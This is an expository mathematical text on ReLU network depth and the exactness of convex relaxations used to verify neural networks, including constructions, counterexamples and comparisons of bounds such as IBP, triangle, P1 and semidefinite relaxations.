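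One hidden layer can't encode every function of two or more variables, so the one-layer argument doesn't cover all functions. A neuron $\rho(w \cdot x + b)$ bends the graph along the whole line $w \cdot x + b = 0$, and the gradient changes by the same amount everywhere on that line. The same is true of a sum of neurons, so its creases run all the way across the domain.

The creases of $\max(0, x, y)$ stop in the middle. One follows the negative $y$-axis, another the negative $x$-axis and the last the diagonal where $x = y > 0$, and all of them end at the origin. No network with one hidden layer can therefore encode this function on a box with the origin in its interior. With two hidden layers it takes only four ReLUs:

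$$\max(0, x, y) = \rho\big(\rho(x - y) + \rho(y) - \rho(-y)\big).$$

Conversely, suppose every crease of a function on a convex domain runs straight across the domain, and the gradient changes by the same amount all along the crease. Subtracting one suitable ReLU per crease leaves a function without creases, which is affine, so one hidden layer is enough. The same holds in higher dimensions, with hyperplanes instead of lines. The one-layer argument applies to exactly these functions.

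### How many hidden layers a function needs

Every piecewise-linear function of $n$ variables is a sum of terms $\pm\max(A_0, \dots, A_n)$, where the $A_i$ are affine functions of the input. The depth that suffices to compute the maximum of $n + 1$ numbers therefore suffices for every such function. Repeatedly taking maxima of pairs computes this maximum with $\lceil \log_2(n+1) \rceil$ hidden layers, which Hertrich and colleagues conjectured in 2021 to be optimal. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues disproved the conjecture in *Better Neural Network Expressivity* (2025) by computing the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers, whereas the pairwise method needs three.

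*Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) used a computer search to represent the maximum of twelve numbers with two hidden layers. The search looks for combinations of terms $\max(P, Q)$, where $P$ and $Q$ are sums of pairwise maxima. Because the maximum is symmetric, checking sorted inputs is enough. On these inputs every pairwise maximum is a known coordinate, so the problem becomes a finite system of linear equations. Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, independently reached eight numbers. In October 2026, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) settled the question in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* by proving that two hidden layers are always enough.

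| Result | Largest maximum with two hidden layers | Hidden layers that suffice for $n$ variables |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament | 4 numbers | $\lceil \log_2(n+1) \rceil$ |
| Bakaev and colleagues | 5 numbers | $\lceil \log_3(n-1) \rceil + 1$, for $n \ge 3$ |
| *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* | 12 numbers | $\lceil \log_6((n+1)/2) \rceil + 1$ |
| Brunck and colleagues | any | 2 |

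Brunck and colleagues prove this by translating functions into polytopes. A maximum of linear functions corresponds to the convex hull of their coefficient vectors, and adding functions corresponds to adding polytopes. A ReLU corresponds to a line segment, so one hidden layer gives sums of segments and differences of such sums. The maximum of $n$ numbers corresponds to a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to $n$ corners. A second hidden layer can also make pyramids whose base is a sum of segments. A combination of these pyramids, with positive and negative coefficients, equals the simplex up to lower-dimensional pieces. Those pieces correspond to maxima of fewer numbers, which they handle by induction.

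Reducing a network's depth can make it much wider. Zimmermann (2026), in *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, gives an explicit formula for the size of a two-layer network for the maximum of $N$ numbers, with a second layer of width $2^{O(N \log N)}$. For three numbers the layers have 7 and 5 neurons, for six they have 22 and 315,872, and for ten the second layer has about 1.25 trillion. The running maximum of ten non-negative numbers needs only 54 neurons, in nine layers. Much smaller two-layer networks exist in some cases. For six numbers, Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, gives a network with layers of only 17 and 41 neurons.

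These depth results are only about encoding. With two hidden layers, $\mathcal{P}_1$ passes the convex hull of the first layer's outputs to the second, and on some networks the false points in that hull make the final bounds inexact. A relaxation that took a single joint hull over both hidden layers would be exact, by the same argument as for one layer. Every piecewise-linear function would then have a network with exact bounds on every convex region, but computing such a hull is at least as hard as verifying the network exactly.

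## Deep networks that defeat every multi-neuron relaxation

The best layerwise relaxation, $\mathcal{P}_1$, bounds every network with one hidden layer exactly, because a linear function has the same minimum and maximum on a set and on its convex hull. With a second hidden layer, the function applied to the first hull is no longer linear, and it can take its lowest value at a point that no input produces. Mao and colleagues (ICLR 2026) used this to prove that the error of $\mathcal{P}_1$ can be arbitrarily large on some networks, and that hulls spanning many layers also fail.

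### A point that no input reaches

Their construction works with a single input $x \in [-1, 1]$. The first hidden layer computes

$$u_1 = \rho(x + 1), \qquad u_2 = \rho(x),$$

and the rest of the network computes

$$f = 2\,|u_1 - 1| + 2\,\big|u_2 - \tfrac12\big|,$$

where each absolute value takes two ReLUs in the second hidden layer.

As $x$ goes from $-1$ to $0$, the pair $(u_1, u_2)$ moves from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$, and as $x$ goes from $0$ to $1$, it moves from there to $(2, 1)$. On the first stretch $u_2$ is 0, so the second term of $f$ is 1 and $f \ge 1$. On the second stretch $f = 2x + 2|x - \tfrac12|$, which stays at 1 until $x = \tfrac12$ and then rises to 3. The true range of $f$ is $[1, 3]$.

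$\mathcal{P}_1$ replaces the bent path with its convex hull, the triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(2,1)$. This triangle contains the midpoint of the path's two ends, $(1, \tfrac12)$, where $f$ is 0. No input produces this point, because $u_1 = 1$ only at $x = 0$, where $u_2 = 0$.

The later layers cannot remove the false point. In $\mathcal{P}_1$, each layer's constraints hold for every point allowed by the layer before. Evaluating the rest of the network from $(1, \tfrac12)$ therefore gives values that satisfy all the later constraints, so the output 0 is allowed. Computing the upper bound as well shows that $\mathcal{P}_1$ returns $[0, 3]$.

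The same reasoning applies wherever one cuts a network into a first part $f_1$ and a second part $f_2$. On an input polytope $X$, the lower bound from $\mathcal{P}_1$ is at most

$$\min f_2\big(\operatorname{conv} f_1(X)\big),$$

and the upper bound is at least the corresponding maximum. $\mathcal{P}_1$ fails whenever $f_2$ goes lower or higher on the hull than it does on the points $f_1$ can really reach. A non-convex reachable set is not enough by itself: the running maximum produces such sets on some boxes, and its bounds stay exact because the false points never give a new extreme value.

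The neuron $u_1$ equals $x + 1$ on the whole interval, so the first layer preserves all information about $x$. The relaxation is still inexact, because at $x = 0$ the hull allows any value of $u_2$ from 0 to $\tfrac12$.

Multiplying the output weights by $T$ raises the true minimum to $T$ but leaves the lower bound at 0. Flipping the sign of the output gives an upper bound that is too high by $T$. For an input region of higher dimension, the network first maps the region onto $[-1, 1]$ with an affine step. Together, these steps prove the theorem.

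**Theorem.** Let $X$ be a convex polytope with more than one point, and let $T > 0$. Then there is a ReLU network whose $\mathcal{P}_1$ lower bound on $X$ is at least $T$ below the true minimum, and another whose upper bound is at least $T$ above the true maximum.

$T$ can be arbitrarily large because the same scaling makes any nonzero error large. The more important result is that the error isn't zero. Two hidden layers are the fewest with which this can happen.

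Mao and colleagues also give a two-input example that shows why non-convex reachable sets are so common. An affine step turns the square $[-1, 1]^2$ into a tilted rectangle with corners $(2, -1)$, $(-1, 2)$, $(0, -3)$ and $(-3, 0)$. The ReLU layer keeps the part of the rectangle in the positive quadrant and flattens the rest onto the axes, which produces a triangle with two spikes that reach $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. The convex hull fills in the space between the spikes, including $(1, 1)$. If the remaining layers compute $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$, the true minimum is 1 and the lower bound is again 0.

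### The same function with exact bounds

Written directly in terms of $x$, the one-dimensional example is

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 1 - 2x & \text{for } -1 \le x \le 0,\\ 1 & \text{for } 0 \le x \le \tfrac12,\\ 4x - 1 & \text{for } \tfrac12 \le x \le 1.\end{cases}$$

This function is convex, so by the theorem of Baader and colleagues it has a network that even the triangle relaxation bounds exactly. Mao and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it takes only a few lines to work out. The network is

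$$1 + 2\rho(-x) + 4\rho\big(x - \tfrac12\big).$$

Both ReLUs are at least 0, which gives the lower bound of 1. On $[-1, 1]$ their chords are $(1 - x)/2$ and $(x + 1)/4$, so the upper bound is

$$1 + (1 - x) + (x + 1) = 3.$$

The triangle bounds are $[1, 3]$, the true range. The table compares the two networks on $[-1, 1]$.

| Relaxation | Two hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | $[0, 6]$ | $[1, 5]$ |
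| DeepPoly-0 | $[0, 3]$ | $[1, 3]$ |
| Triangle | $[0, 3]$ | $[1, 3]$ |
| $\mathcal{P}_1$ | $[0, 3]$ | $[1, 3]$ |
| Hull over the whole network | $[1, 3]$ | $[1, 3]$ |

On the deeper network, $\mathcal{P}_1$ is no tighter than DeepPoly-0, which takes far less computation. The first layer has only one unstable neuron, $u_2$, so the layer's hull is the ordinary triangle. On the shallower network, both ReLUs are zero on the flat piece and increase away from it, and DeepPoly-0 is exact on every box, not only on $[-1, 1]$. On the deeper network, $\mathcal{P}_1$ is inexact on every box with 0 in its interior. For example, on $[-h, h]$ with $h \le \tfrac12$, the true minimum is still 1, but $\mathcal{P}_1$ returns $1 - h$.

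So the incompleteness theorem is about networks. It doesn't prove that any function is impossible to represent with exact bounds, and the function in its proof is an easy one. The theorem about $\max(x, y)$ is stronger in this respect, since it rules out exact single-neuron bounds for every network that computes the maximum.

### Hulls that span many layers

A natural response is to take the convex hull of several consecutive layers jointly. Let $\mathcal{P}_r$ be the relaxation that does this for every $r$ consecutive layers. Mao and colleagues count affine steps and ReLU steps as separate layers, so the example has five layers. For a network with $L$ layers, $\mathcal{P}_L$ is exact because it takes the hull of the whole network's graph. A fixed $r$ might seem certain to fail on a deep enough network, so they let $r$ grow with the depth and ask whether it is enough for $r$ to be some fraction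 $\alpha < 1$ of the number of layers.

**Theorem.** For every $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, every convex polytope $X$ with more than one point and every $T > 0$, there is an $L$-layer ReLU network, for some $L$, on which the relaxation's lower bound over $X$ is too low by at least $T$, even if the relaxation takes convex hulls over $\lfloor \alpha L \rfloor$ layers at a time. The same holds for upper bounds, which are too high by at least $T$.

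The proof pads the example with identity layers, which return their input unchanged. This is easy with ReLUs because the values $u_1$ and $u_2$ are never negative. If the first part has $L_1$ layers and the second has $L_2$, it is enough to pad the network to

$$L = \left\lceil \max\left(\frac1\alpha,\; \frac{L_1 + L_2 + 1}{1 - \alpha}\right)\right\rceil$$

layers. The padding is then longer than the window over which the relaxation takes its hulls, so no window reaches from the first part into the second. For the example, $L_1 = 2$ and $L_2 = 3$.

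| Fraction $\alpha$ | Total layers | Layers per hull | Identity layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 54 | 55 |
| 0.99 | 600 | 594 | 595 |

The relaxation still allows the output 0, as the following assignment shows. Up to the end of the padding, every neuron takes the average of its values in the network's runs at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$. The remaining layers compute their values as usual. A window that starts in the first part ends within the padding, so its values are the average of two true runs and lie in the window's convex hull. A window that starts later contains a correct evaluation, because identity layers map the average to itself. The assignment therefore satisfies every constraint, and its output is $f_2(1, \tfrac12) = 0$.

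A window covering the first part and one identity layer can capture exactly how $u$ depends on $x$. But it can pass only a convex set of values for $u$ to the next window, and that set contains the false point.

For each fraction there is a network that defeats it, but no single network defeats every relaxation, because the convex hull over a network's full depth is exact. The networks are rather artificial. All the neurons in the padding are stable, so a verifier could first merge those layers into their neighbours, which would shrink the 600 layers back to five. The theorem applies to the network as given, without such preprocessing.

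### Relative error

Scaling up the output increases the absolute error but not the relative error. In the first example with factor $T$, the true range is $[T, 3T]$ and $\mathcal{P}_1$ returns $[0, 3T]$, which is 1.5 times as wide for any $T$. Mao and colleagues therefore prove separately that the ratio of the two widths can be arbitrarily large.

The construction uses the first layer $u = (\rho(x),\, \rho(1 - x))$ on $[-1, 1]$. Since $u_1 = 0$ for $x \le 0$ and $u_1 + u_2 = 1$ for $x \ge 0$, the product $u_1(u_1 + u_2 - 1)$ is 0 at every reachable point. The convex hull of these points is the triangle with corners $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 2)$, and there the product reaches $\tfrac14$. Multiplying the product by a large constant and approximating the result with a ReLU network gives a function that hardly varies on the reachable points but has arbitrarily wide bounds under the relaxation.

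Replacing the product by the smaller of its two factors makes the network explicit, with no approximation step. Since $\min(u_1,\, u_1 + u_2 - 1) = u_1 - \rho(1 - u_2)$, it is

$$g(x) = \rho(x) - \rho\big(1 - \rho(1 - x)\big).$$

On $[-1, 1]$ the second term also equals $\rho(x)$, so $g$ is the zero function. It is a deeper version of the toy network $\rho(x) - \rho(x)$, for which $\mathcal{P}_1$ returned $[0, 0]$. Here one copy of $\rho(x)$ appears a layer later than the other, and $\mathcal{P}_1$ loses the relation between them. The formula gives $\tfrac12$ at $(\tfrac12, 1)$, which lies in the hull, and $\mathcal{P}_1$ returns $[0, \tfrac12]$ instead of $[0, 0]$. Adding $\varepsilon\rho(x)$ makes the true range $[0, \varepsilon]$ and keeps the upper bound at $\tfrac12$ or more, so the ratio is at least $1/(2\varepsilon)$.

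With identity layers between the two parts, the result carries over to hulls over any fixed fraction of the layers.

### Other activation functions

The mechanism does not depend on the ReLU, and for $\mathcal{P}_1$, Mao and colleagues extend the theorem to every continuous non-polynomial activation. Networks with such activations can approximate any continuous function, so one of them can approximate a first part with a non-convex reachable set closely enough that its own reachable set is also non-convex. The second part then approximates a large multiple of the distance to a point $c$ that lies in the convex hull of this set but that no input reaches. The true outputs are all large, but the relaxation allows an output near 0.

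The result excludes polynomials because of how it is proved, but the polynomial activation $v \mapsto v^2$ fails in the same way. Suppose the first layer computes $(x+1)^2$ and $(x-1)^2$, and the next affine step combines them into $a = x$ and $b = x^2$. If the output is $a^2 + (b - 1)^2$, its minimum for $x \in [-1, 1]$ is $\tfrac34$, but the convex hull of the parabola contains $(a, b) = (0, 1)$, where the output is 0.

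Hulls over several layers are harder to defeat, because most activations can't form an exact identity layer to use as padding. But the padding only has to preserve three points, two reachable ones and the false point halfway between them. With tanh, these can be $-1$, $1$ and $0$, with each activation followed by multiplication by $1/\tanh(1) \approx 1.313$. The values go from $-1, 0, 1$ to about $-0.762, 0, 0.762$ and back, for as many layers as needed. Other reachable values change ($0.5$ becomes $0.61$, then $0.71$), but none can reach the false point, because tanh never maps two inputs to the same output. A verifier can't simply merge this padding away, because tanh isn't linear on any interval.

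The argument requires an injective activation whose value at the midpoint of some interval is the average of its values at the endpoints. The sigmoid, tanh, arctangent and softsign functions qualify. Softplus fails the midpoint condition because it is strictly convex, and GELU is not injective because it takes some values twice. Mao and colleagues claim the barrier for all non-polynomial activations in their summary, but this proof does not cover all of them when the hulls span several layers.

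### How universal the barrier is

Mao and colleagues prove what they call a "universal convex barrier", which applies to any "fixed" relaxation with finite resources. It does not apply to the convex hull over the whole network, a relaxation in their paper that is exact but grows with the network. Because of this hull, the claim on their conference poster that "no convex relaxation can be complete verifiers", meaning that none is exact on every network, is false if taken literally.

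A less obvious counterexample comes from Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, who rewrote verification exactly as a convex problem. For a neuron with input $v$, let $p = \rho(v)$ and $q = \rho(-v)$. Then

$$p - q = v, \qquad p \ge 0, \qquad q \ge 0, \qquad pq = 0,$$

and only the last condition is not linear. Collect the values $p$ and $q$ of all neurons in one vector $\lambda$, together with slack variables that turn the inequalities on the input into equations. The program adds a matrix $\Lambda$, whose entries stand for the products of all pairs of entries of $\lambda$. It has three kinds of constraints:

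- For every linear equation $a \cdot \lambda = b$ that describes the network or the input region, it also requires $a^\top \Lambda a = b^2$.
- The entry of $\Lambda$ that stands for $pq$ is 0 for every neuron.
- The matrix $\begin{pmatrix} \Lambda & \lambda \\ \lambda^\top & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ is completely positive, meaning that it is a sum of matrices $zz^\top$ in which every $z$ has only non-negative entries.

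These conditions are all convex. To see why they are exact, we can read the sum as a weighted average over several candidate runs $\lambda_k$ of the network, each with non-negative entries. (Terms whose last entry is 0 don't fit this reading, but they vanish because the input region is bounded.) By the first condition, the numbers $a \cdot \lambda_k$ have average $b$ and their squares have average $b^2$. Their variance is therefore 0, so every candidate satisfies $a \cdot \lambda_k = b$. The products $pq$ are non-negative and average to 0, so each of them is 0. Every candidate is therefore a true run of the network, and the program's output is an average of true outputs, which can't lie outside the true range.

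In the first example, $u_1 = 1$ can come from the single run $x = 0$ or from averaging the values 0 and 2 from the runs at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$. $\mathcal{P}_1$ passes on only the value 1. The matrix also records the average of $(u_1 - 1)^2$, which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the next layer cannot treat the average as a single run.

The program is still intractable, since even testing whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. Brown and colleagues point out that all the difficulty comes from this condition, and the rest of the program is linear. Requiring only that the matrix be positive semidefinite and have no negative entries gives a semidefinite program solvable in polynomial time, but the bounds may no longer be exact. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, solved this relaxation in a low-rank form on 100 ReLU networks and matched the exact optimum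 in 95% of the verification instances. Their faster method can stop at a local optimum, which is not a valid bound, so they added a procedure that certifies when the optimum is global.

Mao and colleagues' theorems don't apply to this semidefinite relaxation, because it links products of neuron values across the entire network. The theorems cover only relaxations that constrain the neuron values themselves, with each constraint limited to a run of layers shorter than the network. Mao and colleagues work with linear constraints, but curved ones on the same values would do no better, since every convex set containing the graph also contains its convex hull. Some existing methods that use only linear constraints may also fall outside the theorems' scope. The paper describes the general cutting planes of Huan Zhang and colleagues (2022) as a looser version of the whole-network hull, but counts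 k-ReLU as a looser version of $\mathcal{P}_1$.

Verification is coNP-hard, so if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time relaxation is exact on every network, whatever variables it uses. The theorems of Mao and colleagues don't assume P ≠ NP, and they hold however much computation each hull takes. On their poster, they conclude that the barrier is a reason not to trade efficiency for more precision than current methods offer. That goes further than a worst-case theorem can support, because the existence of bad networks doesn't show how much a tighter relaxation gains on ordinary ones. The semidefinite bounds of Zhang and colleagues suggest that it can gain a good deal.

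## Restoring exact bounds by rewriting the network or splitting the input

The networks that defeat $\mathcal{P}_1$, the relaxation that takes the convex hull of each layer in turn, defeat it only in a particular form and on particular regions. One can therefore replace the network with another that computes the same function, or cut the region into pieces. Mao and colleagues have a result for each change. Their theorem about rewriting is:

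**Theorem.** Let $f$ be a ReLU network and $X$ a convex polytope of inputs. Then there is a ReLU network $g$ that equals $f$ on $X$ and for which $\mathcal{P}_1$ gives exact bounds on $X$.

### Clipping at the true extremes

Take a network with one output $y = f(x)$, and let $m$ and $n$ be the true minimum and maximum of $f$ on $X$. A short way to prove the theorem is to append one more ReLU layer:

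$$g = m + \rho(y - m) - \rho(y - n).$$

If $y$ lies between $m$ and $n$, the first ReLU returns $y - m$ and the second returns 0, so $g = y$. On $X$, $y$ always lies in this range, so $g$ equals $f$ there. If $y$ is below $m$, both ReLUs return 0 and $g = m$. If $y$ is above $n$, $g = m + (y - m) - (y - n) = n$. The output therefore stays in $[m, n]$ for every real number $y$, including values that $f$ never takes.

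$\mathcal{P}_1$ may allow such values, because the hulls of earlier layers can contain false points. Suppose it confines $y$ only to some wider interval $[L, U]$. In the new layer, it allows averages of the true triples

$$\big(y,\; \rho(y - m),\; \rho(y - n)\big), \qquad y \in [L, U].$$

Since $g$ is linear in the triple, every output that $\mathcal{P}_1$ allows is an average of numbers between $m$ and $n$, and so lies between them. The bounds can't be narrower than the true range, so they are exactly $[m, n]$. This holds however loose $L$ and $U$ are.

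For example, the two-hidden-layer network from the incompleteness theorem has true range $[1, 3]$ on $[-1, 1]$, but $\mathcal{P}_1$ returns $[0, 3]$. Appending $1 + \rho(y - 1) - \rho(y - 3)$ raises the lower bound to 1.

A network with several outputs needs two extra neurons per output. The bounds are then exact for each output separately, but not necessarily for differences between outputs. Verifying that one class score exceeds another requires making their difference an output and clipping it.

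This construction requires $m$ and $n$, which are the numbers a verifier is supposed to find, and computing them is coNP-hard in general. If guessed clipping levels are too far apart, the function stays the same, but the bounds improve only as far as those levels. If they are too close together, $g$ differs from $f$ somewhere on $X$, and ruling this out means proving that $f$ stays between the levels, which is the original verification problem. The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but Mao and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly give a practical algorithm.

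### Copying the input

Mao and colleagues give a different proof. They add $d$ neurons to every hidden layer, one for each input coordinate, to carry $x$ unchanged to the last hidden layer. (A ReLU can do this because $\rho(t - u) + u = t$ whenever $t \ge u$.) The output gives these copies of $x$ zero weight. Since the last hidden layer now contains $x$, they conclude that $\mathcal{P}_1$ computes the convex hull of the graph of $f$, which has the same minimum and maximum as $f$.

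This doesn't work, and the network from the incompleteness theorem is a counterexample. Its first layer computes $u_1 = \rho(x+1)$ and $u_2 = \rho(x)$, and the rest computes $2|u_1 - 1| + 2|u_2 - \tfrac12|$. Add a copy of the input, $c = x + 1$, and carry it through the second layer as well. The first layer then outputs

$$(c, u_1, u_2) = (0, 0, 0) \ \text{ at } x = -1, \qquad (c, u_1, u_2) = (2, 2, 1) \ \text{ at } x = 1.$$

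The midpoint $(1, 1, \tfrac12)$ lies in the layer's hull. At this point, $c$ has the value it takes at $x = 0$, but $u_2$ is nonzero when it should be 0. Applying the second layer to these values gives an output of 0. The true minimum is still 1, so copying the input hasn't helped.

The error is to infer that, because the last hidden layer contains $x$, the layer's hull gives the hull of the graph. $\mathcal{P}_1$ takes that hull over everything the previous layer passed on, which includes points where the other neurons don't have the values the network would compute from the copy of $x$. Extra copies of $x$ only add coordinates to the hull, so Mao and colleagues' lemma about cutting a network into two parts still applies.

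The clip shows that the theorem is still true, but it gives exact bounds only on the region it was built for. If the copying argument were correct, it would prove more. Copying doesn't require $m$ and $n$, and the same copies would work for every polytope inside the domain, so every piecewise-linear function would have a network with exact $\mathcal{P}_1$ bounds on every box.

### Intervals can do this too

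In their abstract, Mao and colleagues say that single-neuron relaxations are unable to achieve exactness by rewriting the network. For one fixed region this is false, even for interval propagation (IBP). The trick is to nest the two ReLUs of the clip instead of subtracting one from the other:

$$h = n - \rho\big((n - m) - \rho(f - m)\big).$$

This has the same form as the step used earlier for monotone functions, with $f$ in place of the input. On $X$, the inner ReLU returns $f - m$ because $f \ge m$. The outer ReLU then receives $n - f$, which is also nonnegative, so $h = n - (n - f) = f$.

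The paper doesn't consider this network, but its interval bounds take only five lines to work out. Let $[L, U]$ be the bounds that IBP returns for $f$. They contain the true range, so $L \le m$ and $n \le U$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
f - m &\in [L - m,\; U - m],\\
\rho(f - m) &\in [0,\; U - m],\\
(n - m) - \rho(f - m) &\in [n - U,\; n - m],\\
\rho\big((n - m) - \rho(f - m)\big) &\in [0,\; n - m],\\
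h &\in [m,\; n].
\end{aligned}$$

The second line uses $L \le m$, and the fourth uses $n \le U$. If $X$ is not a box, IBP can start from the smallest box around it, because the calculation only needs valid bounds for $f$ on $X$. DeepPoly-0 and the triangle relaxation are at least as tight as IBP, so they are also exact for $h$. For DeepPoly-1, we replace each $\rho(v)$ with $v + \rho(-v)$.

So every piecewise-linear function, of any number of variables, has a network with exact interval bounds on any one region. The advantage of $\mathcal{P}_1$ here is only that it also accepts the subtracted form of the clip. The triangle relaxation does not always do so. Let $[L, U]$ now be the triangle's bounds for $y$, with $L < U$. Its upper bound for the subtracted form is reached at $y = n$, where the first ReLU can be as high as its chord and the second can be 0:

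$$m + \frac{(U - m)(n - L)}{U - L} \;=\; n + \frac{(U - n)(m - L)}{U - L}.$$

The lower bound is too low by the same amount. If the original bounds were exact at one end, the error disappears at both ends. The table shows a case with errors at both ends, where the true range is $[0, 1]$ but every relaxation bounds $y$ by $[-1, 2]$.

| Clip | IBP | Triangle | $\mathcal{P}_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracted, $\rho(y) - \rho(y - 1)$ | $[-1, 2]$ | $[-1/3, 4/3]$ | $[0, 1]$ |
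| Nested, $1 - \rho(1 - \rho(y))$ | $[0, 1]$ | $[0, 1]$ | $[0, 1]$ |

### Every box instead of one

To support their claim, Mao and colleagues cite Baader and colleagues' theorem that no network for $\max(x, y)$ has exact triangle bounds. But Baader and colleagues call a network's bounds exact only if they are exact on every box, and their theorem doesn't hold for the square $[0, 1]^2$ alone.

The nested clip shows the difference. Let $f = y + \rho(x - y)$, which computes the maximum, and clip it for the unit square, where $m = 0$ and $n = 1$:

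$$h = 1 - \rho\big(1 - \rho(f)\big).$$

On the unit square, the triangle's upper bound for $f$ is $3/2$, and the clip reduces it to 1, which is exact. On a square centred on the diagonal, the triangle's upper bound for $f$ exceeds the true maximum by half the side length, so on the smaller square $[0.4, 0.6]^2$ the triangle gives the bounds $[0.4, 0.7]$. Both ReLUs in the clip are stable on that interval, so the clip leaves the upper bound at 0.7, although the true maximum is 0.6.

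| Box | True range | IBP, clipped | Triangle, clipped | $\mathcal{P}_1$, no clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $[0, 1]^2$ | $[0, 1]$ | $[0, 1]$ | $[0, 1]$ | $[0, 1]$ |
| $[0.4, 0.6]^2$ | $[0.4, 0.6]$ | $[0.4, 0.8]$ | $[0.4, 0.7]$ | $[0.4, 0.6]$ |

A clip at 0.6 would restore exact bounds on the small square, but the network would then return 0.6 at $(1, 1)$ and no longer compute the maximum on the large square. By the impossibility theorem for the maximum, no network that computes it has exact bounds on every box under this relaxation. With $\mathcal{P}_1$, if $y$ passes through the hidden layer, the bounds are exact on every box in the unit square without a clip.

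The separation between single-neuron and multi-neuron relaxations therefore holds, but it depends on requiring exact bounds on every box. The rewriting theorem does not cover that requirement, and the evidence for the separation comes from the maximum function.

That evidence supports a broader conclusion than Mao and colleagues draw. Every convex piecewise-linear function is a maximum of affine functions, $\max(A_1(x), \dots, A_N(x))$. A first affine step can compute all the $A_i$, and it maps any input polytope to another polytope. The network that keeps a running maximum has exact $\mathcal{P}_1$ bounds on every polytope in its domain, even when its inputs depend on each other. So every convex piecewise-linear function of several variables has a network that $\mathcal{P}_1$ bounds exactly on every box, and negating the output extends this to concave functions. The same holds for $g(f(x))$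 if $f$ is convex and $g$ is a piecewise-linear function of one variable, because $\mathcal{P}_1$ confines $f(x)$ to its true range and can then bound $g$ exactly on that range.

The question seems to be open for the remaining functions. Functions that need only one hidden layer can be bounded exactly, whether or not they are convex. Baader and colleagues' result about joint bounds covers only functions of one variable, and Mao and colleagues' result covers only one region at a time. The incompleteness theorems don't settle the question because they concern particular networks.

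### Splitting the input

Splitting the input requires neither changing the network nor knowing the answer beforehand. Branch-and-bound verifiers, which Mao and colleagues describe as the most effective current complete verifiers, bound the output on the whole input region, split the region if the bounds are too loose, and repeat this on the pieces. The lowest of the lower bounds and the highest of the upper bounds then hold for the whole region.

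$\mathcal{P}_1$ returns the true range of $f$ on a piece $H$ of the input if $H$ is a convex polytope and its image is still a convex polytope after each hidden layer and the affine step that follows it. A convex set is its own convex hull, so $\mathcal{P}_1$ adds no false points at any layer.

In the example with true range $[1, 3]$, the first layer bends the interval $[-1, 1]$ into a path with a corner at $x = 0$. Splitting there gives two pieces, each of which the layer maps to a straight segment:

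| Piece | $(u_1, u_2)$ | Output | $\mathcal{P}_1$ bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $[-1, 0]$ | $(x + 1,\; 0)$ | $1 - 2x$ | $[1, 3]$ |
| $[0, 1]$ | $(x + 1,\; x)$ | $2x + 2\lvert x - \tfrac12\rvert$ | $[1, 3]$ |

Without the split, the lower bound was 0.

Finitely many pieces are always enough, because the network has finitely many activation patterns, which record whether each ReLU is active. The inputs that share a pattern form a convex piece on which the network is affine, and affine maps preserve convexity. But $\mathcal{P}_1$ is often exact with fewer pieces. In this example, it doesn't need a split at $x = \tfrac12$, where the second layer has another kink.

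Mao and colleagues sketch an algorithm that goes through the network layer by layer and keeps a list of pieces and their current images. When a layer makes an image non-convex, the algorithm splits the piece into as few parts with convex images as possible. They note that splitting pieces and merging redundant ones can both take a lot of computation, and they leave a practical version to later work.

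The convexity condition is not always necessary for a given network, although they also call it necessary. For example, the running maximum produces non-convex images on some boxes, and $\mathcal{P}_1$ is exact there without any split. A non-convex image implies only that *some* choice of later layers would make the bounds inexact.

### How many pieces

Write $\mathcal{A}$ for the number of activation patterns that occur on the region. Mao and colleagues compare the worst-case numbers of pieces that branch-and-bound needs for exact bounds with the two kinds of relaxation:

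$$\text{pieces with multi-neuron bounds} \;\le\; \mathcal{A} \;\le\; \text{pieces with single-neuron bounds}.$$

The first inequality holds because splitting the input by activation pattern makes every neuron stable on each piece, so even DeepPoly represents the network there exactly, as an affine function. The argument for the second inequality is that a single-neuron relaxation is guaranteed to be exact only when a piece contains no unstable neuron.

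IBP can do much worse than $\mathcal{A}$. For $y + \rho(x - y)$ on $[0, 1]^2$ there are only two patterns, but no finite number of boxes gives exact interval bounds. One of the boxes must contain the corner $(1, 1)$, so it has the form $[p, 1] \times [q, 1]$ with $q < 1$. IBP bounds $x - y$ by $1 - q$ and $y$ by 1, which adds up to $2 - q$, more than the true maximum of 1. The excess shrinks with the boxes, so proving that the output stays below 1.01 takes only finitely many. (With the nested clip at 1, IBP is exact on the whole square at once, though again only because the clip contains the answer.)

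The largest gap between the two kinds of relaxation in the paper comes from the running maximum of $d$ numbers, $u_{i+1} = x_{i+1} + \rho(u_i - x_{i+1})$ with $u_1 = x_1$. On $[0, 1]^d$, each of its $d - 1$ unstable neurons can be active or inactive independently of the others, giving $2^{d-1}$ patterns. $\mathcal{P}_1$ is exact on the whole box, so it needs only one piece. With single-neuron bounds, Mao and colleagues split on the first neuron, which gives $u_2 = x_1$ in one half and $u_2 = x_2$ in the other. Each half still has to compute the maximum of $d - 1$ numbers. The triangle relaxation can't bound this maximum exactly on the given network, so the verifier has to keep splitting until it has gone through all $2^{d-1}$ patterns, or 512 for ten numbers.

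This count depends on which neuron the verifier splits first. If it starts with the last neuron, the output in the inactive piece is $x_d$, which lies in $[0, 1]$, so that piece needs no further splitting even though all the earlier neurons are still unstable. In the active piece, the output is $u_{d-1}$, and the verifier splits the preceding neuron next. Each split leaves at most one piece to split further, so the triangle relaxation gets exact bounds with $d$ pieces, one for each input that can be the largest.

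| Numbers | $\mathcal{P}_1$ | Triangle, last neuron first | Triangle, first neuron first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 512 |
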